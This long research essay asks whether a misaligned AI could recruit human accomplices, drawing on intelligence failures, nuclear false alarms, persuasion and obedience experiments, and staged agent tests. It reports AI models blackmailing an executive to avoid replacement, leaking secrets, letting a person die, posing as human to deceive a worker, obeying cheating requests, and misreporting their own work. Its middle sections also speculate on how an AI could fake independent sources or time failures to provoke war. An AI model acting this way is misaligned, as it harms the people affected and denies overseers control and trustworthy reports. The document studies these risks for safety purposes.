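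In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. They were crude forgeries, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA still hadn't tried to authenticate them when President Bush referred to African uranium in a speech in January 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgery as soon as it examined the documents.

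The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. But its mandate didn't cover whether the administration had manipulated the intelligence, as WordDisk's *Iraq Intelligence Commission* points out. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* says that the White House ignored evidence from UN inspectors that disproved Curveball's account, and that the CIA punished critics within the agency. After the war, analysts who wanted the CIA to admit it had been duped lost their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

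The people who believed Curveball probably did more to bring about the war than he did. Without him, the government would still have misjudged Iraq's nuclear programme and strongly wanted to remove Saddam, and it might well have gone to war anyway. More sceptical agencies could hardly have accepted his story after satellite images showed a wall that contradicted it. Curveball did make the public case for war more definite and more frightening, though nobody can say how many votes or allies that won.

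This limits what an AI could achieve by lying, because a false report would be much less likely to start a war that no powerful person wanted. But Curveball could lie to only a few governments, while an AI could study many and tell each one what it already suspected. It could also make the false evidence appear to come from several independent people, which would fool an analyst who only counted sources.

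### The 2010 flash crash

A false belief about Iraq took three years to cause harm, but an error can spread through an automated market in minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to nearly 1,000 points (about 9%) below the previous day's close. It regained more than half of the loss within about twenty minutes.

Two US regulators traced the flash crash of May 6, 2010 to one investor's order to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion. Their report didn't name the investor, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) says that other accounts widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the order relied on a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume was high that afternoon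 partly because high-speed traders were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth, so it was a poorer sign than usual of how many buyers there were. The program therefore sold faster just as real buyers were disappearing.

The seller had no check on price, but when the price fell too quickly, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers then returned, and the price began to recover.

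People disagree about how much the seller caused. Bart Chilton, a member of the futures regulator, says in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had already made the market nervous and buyers scarce. The exchange argued that the order was a legitimate hedge, that it made up less than 9% of trading while it ran, and that more than half of it went through after prices had started to rise.

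Five years later, American prosecutors charged a second possible culprit, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had placed large sell orders to push prices down, intending to cancel them. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and the authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash. But he had used the same trick on many other days without causing a crash, and he switched his program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

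Either trader may have made a difference on an afternoon when the market was already close to failing, but probably not on a calm day. Someone who wanted to cause a crash would therefore need good timing more than a lot of money. This crash did little lasting damage because people could see that the prices were absurd and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades, which can't be done with a missile launch.

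### Nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The press reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software testing the computers with a simulated attack had somehow reached the live display, and nobody could later reproduce the exact fault.

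NORAD sent the same false picture of an attack to the Pentagon and the command in charge of the bombers, but both also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed none. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described this check in a memo to President Carter enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute and dismissed the warning in less than six, and that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. He found the episode reassuring overall.

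Other accounts are more alarming. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. A later National Security Archive publication states that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, recalled that a call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning, and that Brzezinski came within a minute of phoning the president. Gates dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to another false alarm in June 1980.

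The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system showed the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

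Petrov may not have prevented a war by himself, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors could also have waited for radar confirmation. But relations with the United States were terrible after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. If he had reported the alarm as real, frightened leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to believe him. Petrov, who had helped write the system's instructions, thought that a colleague with purely military training might well have reported an attack.

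### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for such failures. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see, and tightly coupled if each step quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to stop or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely ruins the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that small failures in such a system will eventually combine into a large accident. He called these accidents "normal" because he considered them inevitable, even if rare.

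Perrow doubted that better management could solve this problem, because complexity requires the people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires them to follow instructions exactly. Safety devices may not help either, because each one adds another part that can fail or confuse somebody.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which seemed much safer than his theory would suggest. These organisations put safety first, trained constantly and had people check one another's work. They also changed how they made decisions in an emergency. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger on the flight deck can stop a landing. If these researchers are right, an organisation can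 have discipline and still let people on the spot use their own judgement.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses that resembled Perrow's accidents, even though this history seemed to favour the high-reliability school, since the military had every reason to prevent an accidental war and none had occurred. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. Officers realised the warning was false only when no explosion followed.

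Sagan also found that a safeguard could create a new danger. In the 1960s, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons circled near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the base and cut off communications, the accident might have looked like an attack.

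Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. He added that organisations often fail to learn from near misses because people want to avoid blame. Officials blamed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap computer chip or a person with the wrong tape, but Sagan saw faults in the design of the whole system. La Porte objected that his group had never promised perfect safety and that the two theories were complementary. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because a system that has never had a serious accident might still have one later.

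### What near misses show

An obvious objection to Sagan is that a near miss shows the safeguards working. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) make this case in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after investigating two alarms in June 1980, when a faulty chip put random numbers of missiles on the screens. Bomber crews started their engines, but people soon saw that the sensors showed nothing and that the numbers followed no sensible pattern. Over eighteen months, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have been threatening. Only four incidents went to the next level, and none reached the level that would have involved the president.

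The military also learned from the alarms of June 1980. Until then, the duty officer at the bomber command had to alert crews at any sign of an attack. Afterwards, he usually had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting crews. This change supports the high-reliability school, although the June alarms came only seven months after officials had fixed the cause of the previous alarm.

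But a short record of success can't show that a system is very safe. At the usual 95% confidence level, four serious alarms without a war are compatible with a chance of war as high as 53% per alarm. Even a hundred such alarms would be compatible with a chance of about 3%. The true risk was surely much lower than 53%, because officers had several independent reasons to disbelieve the screens, but that conclusion depends on how the system works rather than on its record.

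The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that errors may eventually coincide to make a false warning convincing. A country that plans to fire its missiles before enemy warheads land has less time to notice the mistake. William Odom, then a military assistant in the White House, opposed such plans in 1979 because the warning systems were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive (2019). The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that a false report of a missile off Oregon had woken him at four in the morning that October and left him wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

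Perrow's accidents happen when failures coincide by chance. An AI that wanted a war could wait for a crisis and try to make several failures happen at once, so the record of accidents probably understates the danger from a deliberate attempt. But a false message alone would not have started a war in 1979 or 1983. The AI would also have had to falsify the readings from separate sensors at the same time, or persuade leaders to ignore them, which is much harder than deceiving one printer.

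### AI as an extra check or a missing one

Recent evidence on whether AI adds or removes checks comes mostly from medicine and office work. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI replaced the second radiologist for most breast scans. In results published in 2025, this method found 29% more cancers than the usual two radiologists and reduced scan reading by 44%. A follow-up in 2026 found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. An AI can replace a human check and improve the result, perhaps because it makes different mistakes from the remaining radiologist.

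By contrast, a Polish study published in 2025 suggests that doctors may lose skill after they start using AI. Doctors at four centres, working without AI, found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of colonoscopy patients before the centres introduced AI to help find growths, and in 22% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial. But if the doctors did lose some skill, using AI weakened the check that patients would need if the AI failed.

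In the same year, the consulting firm Deloitte repaid part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government. The firm had used AI, and the report contained references to work that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher who knew the field noticed the errors after the government published the report. The reviewers at the firm and the department presumably thought somebody else had checked the references, much as the CIA's division chief assumed there were other sources besides Curveball.

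None of these AI systems was trying to mislead anybody. A misaligned AI that handled an institution's correspondence could answer the question meant to expose it, as Reis could when Waterlow's letter to the governor reached him. A second AI might catch the deception, but not if it got all its information from the first. For a decision as large as printing a country's money, somebody should also confirm the order with the governor by telephone.

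## Experiments on whether people follow, believe and act for an AI

The historical cases of forgers, spies and plotters show people acting for other people. Experiments can show more directly how people respond to an AI, because researchers can randomly assign volunteers to an AI or a human and compare the results. Most of these experiments measure opinions. When researchers measure actions, they usually ask for small, legal favours, which are far less than an AI would need from an accomplice.

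### Changing people's minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 people. Training models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more so. Both methods worked by getting models to produce more information, but they also made what the models said less accurate. Using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual mattered less, so a limited AI might be very persuasive if somebody had trained it to be.

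Studies have reached different results on whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found a negligible average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. But it included few studies, and their results varied a lot with the model, the topic and the design of the conversation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that AI was more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade. In the quiz it used, persuaders tried to steer players towards right or wrong answers, and players who believed a false argument earned less.

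*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made a tougher comparison. British volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

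| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 4.1 |

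Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. No individual debater or member of the public was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were nearly as likely to think their partner was lying when it wasn't as when it was.

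This is a problem for an AI trying to pass as a person, as it probably would when recruiting accomplices. If it answers every message with 300 words in under a second, it is obviously not a person typing. If it slows down to seem human, it loses its lead over the best human persuaders. But it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

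Most of the change in opinion faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked volunteers the same questions again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This decay doesn't matter to an AI that needs someone to do one thing soon after a conversation, but an AI that needs officials to stay loyal for years would have to keep talking to them, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep working.

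### Signing petitions and giving money

Changing someone's opinion is useful to an AI only if it affects what somebody does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The models talked to people for about seven minutes without disclosing that the conversation was meant to persuade. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address.

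In an experiment with 8,000 participants, talking to the persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. In a second experiment, with 9,950 participants and different instructions for the AI, the increase was 19.7 points. These effects match or exceed those of many face-to-face campaigns.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the AI choose freely among the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points. Across the strategies, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was only 0.18. With just eight strategies to compare, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so opinion and action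 may be more closely related than this suggests.

Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The AI was better at getting sympathisers to act than at turning opponents into activists. Getting sympathisers to act is the more worrying ability, because a recruiter needs only the few most willing people. The Russian cases fit this pattern, since people who answer an advertisement on a pro-Wagner channel don't need converting.

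Hackenburg's team found a similar result for charitable donations in the last of their 2026 experiments on expert persuaders. They compared an AI with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

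One task in the petition experiments asked for effort instead of a signature or spare change. People could click a button up to 100 times, and each click raised three pence for the campaign. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when one petition about child poverty was excluded. If AI persuasion has so little effect on whether people do a minute or two of boring work, it may have a tiny effect on whether most people would commit arson.

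### Winning a stranger's trust

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks and then talk them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did little except find targets and talk to them. An AI that did this work would replace about 260 accomplices, any of whom might escape and go to the police.

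The researchers then had 22 volunteers text two new friends for a week. Both seemed to be people, but one was an AI that made typing mistakes, paused before replying and went offline at night. Volunteers trusted the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each friend asked them to install a harmless app. They complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's.

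Those percentages represent ten people against four, so the gap is less impressive than it looks. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals. The volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most real targets probably ignore the first message.

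The experiment is better evidence that an AI can hide what it is for a week. Some volunteers became suspicious, but nearly all of them accepted an excuse. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Separately, the researchers tested three commercial models playing this role by asking each one whether it was an AI, using five different questions 20 times each. The models kept pretending to be human in all 300 conversations.

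Phishing requires far less trust, because the sender wants only a click. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues with 101 participants, 54% of recipients clicked a link in personalised emails that an AI had researched and written by itself. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic phishing emails. The groups were too small to rule out a substantial difference between the AI and the experts. A click can make someone an unwitting accomplice if it gives an attacker access to their employer's network.

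### Cheating through a machine

An accomplice usually has to do something wrong, and none of the experiments so far involved that. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a simple test of honesty. People roll a die ten times in private and report the results, earning one cent per point reported. Someone who always reports a six earns 60 cents, while an honest person can expect 35 cents.

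When people reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. Others had software report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest if they had to specify what to report for each roll, and only about half were if they chose examples for the software to learn from. If they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. Two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, produced almost the same results.

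The dial probably made cheating easier because participants never had to say, even to themselves, that they wanted the software to lie. An AI with a harmful plan could exploit this by asking a manager to approve a goal and leaving out the details. The manager might suspect that something was wrong but would have little reason to ask. Getting help this way would be easier than persuading managers to break a rule themselves. But moving a dial in a game for a few cents is much less serious than approving a suspicious payment at work, and some participants may have thought the researchers wanted them to maximise profit.

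In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI to report the rolls. There was no clear sign that they asked the AI to cheat more often. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the AI model GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests to cheat as much as possible, while people carried out 42%, even though they could earn a bonus by following instructions. In a similar game about paying tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. The models are now old, and they complied much less when explicitly forbidden to cheat in that particular task.

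The human figures are more relevant to accomplices. Between a quarter and two-fifths of people followed a stranger's clearly dishonest instructions, and most refused. A recruiter would therefore have to expect many refusals even for an offence this trivial. But these instructions came from people, so the experiment doesn't show whether more or fewer would have cheated for an AI.

### Taking orders from a machine

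The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% continued to 450 volts.

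More people continued if the experimenter seemed legitimate, gave direct orders and was consistent. When Milgram's experimenter gave orders by telephone instead of in person, only about one in five participants went to the end, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than they reported. An AI that communicates by text would have the same difficulty getting people to obey from a distance, and it wouldn't have the authority that Milgram's experimenter got from Yale University.

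In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński had a robot act as the experimenter in a milder version of Milgram's procedure, with only ten shock buttons. Two people withdrew when the robot gave the orders and two when a human did, according to Science in Poland. The volunteers had come to a university laboratory and the robot was in the room with them, so they may have been obeying the researchers who put it there. In other research at the same university, 63% of people obeyed a robot supervisor and 75% obeyed a human one, according to SWPS University, and people worked more slowly for the robot.

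A 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology suggests that people may follow a machine even after seeing it fail. A robot led volunteers to a room, and researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed away from the door the volunteers had come in by. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, although half had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. They had no reason to think that following it would hurt anybody, so the result is weak evidence about willing accomplices. It is more relevant to an official who has a few minutes to act on an urgent warning from an AI.

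### Help in the laboratory

An AI might also find accomplices who are willing but unable to do what it asks. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed, and it is unclear how much expert advice would have helped. Recent trials have tested the effect of such advice more directly, using safe materials.

AI models are very good at answering questions about laboratory work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Novices can use some of this knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and even with AI the novices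 got most answers wrong.

People working with AI did much less well on physical tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading mid-2025 AI models without some of their usual safety filters. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

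So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The AI group did get further in nearly every part of the work. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. For the group in the earlier example, with a 10% chance at each of four steps, a 1.4-fold improvement at every step would raise the chance of completing all four from one in 10,000 to about one in 2,600.

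*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published with another colleague in November 2026, found that the result was partly due to bad advice. Some readers had taken it as proof that laboratory work depends on skills people can't learn from text. In one task, participants had to plan on a computer before doing the physical work. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had a workable plan and that only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Laboratory notebooks showed that just 29 had actually used a workable plan, so the success rate for the physical part may have been as high as 41%.

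The people who planned well may also have been better with their hands, so correcting everyone's plan might not have raised the others to their success rate. But the reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the 2025 trial probably understates how much current AI would help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, still calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed.

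Public laboratory trials also seem to have tested only novices, leaving out the people who might benefit most. A small group with some experience could ask better questions and notice more of the AI's mistakes. The novices also decided what to ask and when. An AI in charge of an operation could demand photographs at every stage and tell people what to do next, which might work better if its helpers would put up with it.

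### From a petition to a crime

The experiments that come closest to testing accomplices differ greatly in what people risked and whom they could have hurt.

| What people did | What it cost them | Whom it could have hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Signed a petition | Their name and email address | Nobody |
| Gave away part of a bonus | Up to £1 | Nobody |
| Installed an app for an online friend | A few minutes | Nobody, as far as they knew |
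| Cheated at dice through software or another person | Perhaps some guilt | The researchers, by a few cents |
| Pressed shock buttons for a robot | Possibly some distress | A stranger, as far as they knew |

People did not risk prison or their job in any of these experiments. Milgram's volunteers believed they might be seriously hurting someone, but their instructions came from a human, who also told them that the shocks would cause no permanent damage. The 19.7-point increase in petition signing does not show that AI could increase sabotage by anything like as much. The clicking task suggests that the effect shrinks quickly as the favour becomes more demanding.

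Experiments like these also can't rule out that an AI could recruit saboteurs, because they measure averages, while a recruiter can succeed by finding very rare people. If one person in 10,000 would set fire to a warehouse for an AI that offered enough money, a study with 7,000 participants would have only about an even chance of including such a person. Even then, the researchers wouldn't identify that person unless they made the offer.

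In the most informative experiment, an AI would contact thousands of strangers without saying it was an AI, offer them money to commit a serious crime, and record how many went through with it. No ethics committee would approve this. A real crime could hurt someone, while a staged one would require researchers to deceive people who hadn't agreed to take part, and then tell some of them that they had just attempted a serious crime such as arson. Encouraging someone to commit a crime is also illegal in many countries, even if the crime never happens.

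Ethics rules limit much milder experiments too. Gressel and colleagues couldn't take their volunteers' money, the aim of a romance scam, so they asked them to install an app instead. Researchers may now repeat Milgram's procedure only up to a supposed 150 volts, according to Science in Poland. Psychologists often treat this as a reasonable substitute because about four-fifths of Milgram's volunteers who went past 150 volts continued to the end. Nobody has shown that the same would be true if a machine gave the orders.

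Researchers have found ways around some of these limits. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006), volunteers gave shocks to a computer-generated woman. They knew she wasn't real, yet those who could see and hear her tended to react as if she were. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) avoids deception by using real but only mildly painful shocks. Pairs of volunteers take turns giving and receiving them, and the experimenter can vary whether they earn money for it.

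Researchers could use Caspar's method to compare orders from a person with orders from an AI that communicates only by text. They could make the same comparison in Köbis's dice game by having an AI ask people to cheat. Both experiments would be cheap and probably acceptable to an ethics committee. They would show whether people are more or less willing to do something slightly wrong when they know an AI is asking, and whether they comply more when the AI pretends to be human.

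## Staged tests of AI agents that deal with people

No matter how readily people comply, an AI gets accomplices only if it tries to use people and can keep doing so. Researchers have mostly used simulations to test whether AI agents try to use people, with a model playing an agent at an invented organisation and software playing the humans. They have mostly tested whether agents can keep doing so by giving them small, legal projects that involve real staff and customers.

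The best-known early test is a 2023 evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, in which GPT-4 misled a TaskRabbit worker hired to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether the client was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was one and invent an excuse. It claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA. Researchers helped GPT-4 so much that the lie was the main thing it contributed by itself.

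### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers in a project called *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model played an AI that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. Its instructions were to serve American interests. It then learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive was about to replace it with an AI that shared this outlook, and that the executive was having an affair. Most of the models blackmailed the executive at least some of the time, though nobody had told them to.

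Blackmail would have made Johnson a coerced accomplice, because he could cancel the replacement and the AI couldn't. Anthropic also ran versions with only the threat of replacement or only the conflict over goals. In one of these, the AI could leak military blueprints to someone who claimed to work for a rival company. In the most extreme version, Johnson was stuck in a room with too little oxygen, and the AI could cancel the call to emergency services. The table gives results for six of the models, and each figure comes from 100 runs.

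| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with goal conflict only | Cancelling the emergency call, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

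Without a threat or a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of one model ended in a leak. The models apparently didn't set out to harm people, but pressure was enough to make them do it. Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs when directly ordered not to use personal affairs as leverage, down from 96% without the order.

The main criticism is that Anthropic closed off most alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). One of them, Aengus Lynch, tried hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude, according to a post reproduced in *Was Anthropics case study where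 agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* He was shocked that the same prompts worked on other companies' models.

In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi reports that the writer nostalgebraist dismissed the approach as "deeply, offensively unserious work". Thezvi thinks nostalgebraist raised very good points but held the research to an unreasonable standard.

The critic later wrote three versions of the story with a more ordinary plot, in which a company switches one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a competitor's model. Claude blackmailed somebody in only one of 30 runs, but in about half of them it tried to stop the switch, for example by telling other employees about the affair or inventing technical problems. In one of these versions, Claude no longer resisted in any of the ten runs after the critic deleted an instruction to consider what the situation meant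 for its goals. Deleting the same instruction from Anthropic's original story didn't stop the blackmail.

Small details of the wording therefore matter a great deal, and the 96% figure is not an estimate of how often an office assistant will blackmail its boss. But the tests establish that several leading models of 2025 would coerce a person without anyone suggesting it. The targets weren't real, so the tests can't show whether a real person in Johnson's position would have given in.

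### How later models score

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. An independent replication in 2026 covered 22 models from nine developers and varied their instructions. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models misbehaved in at most 1% of runs, even when they were told that nobody would review their actions. But DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs and let the executive die in all of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95%.

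The worst models matter more here than the average model, because one misaligned AI is enough to recruit someone. DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. If someone traced a plot to such a model, its developer couldn't switch off every copy.

The Claude scores improved partly because Anthropic worked out what had gone wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues explain in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. When it was given an email account and secrets about an office, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

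Training a model on thousands of similar stories in which the AI resisted temptation only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Adding good reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%. Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with much less data, and also led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

A model can therefore score well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on stories resembling the test and almost never blackmails, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 does. As with the nuclear alarms, a clean record over 100 runs is compatible with a true blackmail rate of about 3%. That rate would be a serious problem for a model with millions of users, though very few of them would give it a reason to blackmail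 anyone.

Newer models aren't always better behaved. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes went ahead using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

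Neither fault involves recruiting anyone, though both would help an AI that was trying to recruit people. The case is more encouraging about the tests, because they led OpenAI to give up its most capable model. OpenAI also says that an alignment evaluation can block a model before OpenAI's staff start using it, but a company can act only on the problems its tests detect.

### Steering an employee

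*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation that comes closest to recruitment. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a safety team at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate how well its new model resisted misuse. It raised this with the team, then with the company's leaders, who said they had considered the matter and were confident in the result. Atlas accepted their decision.

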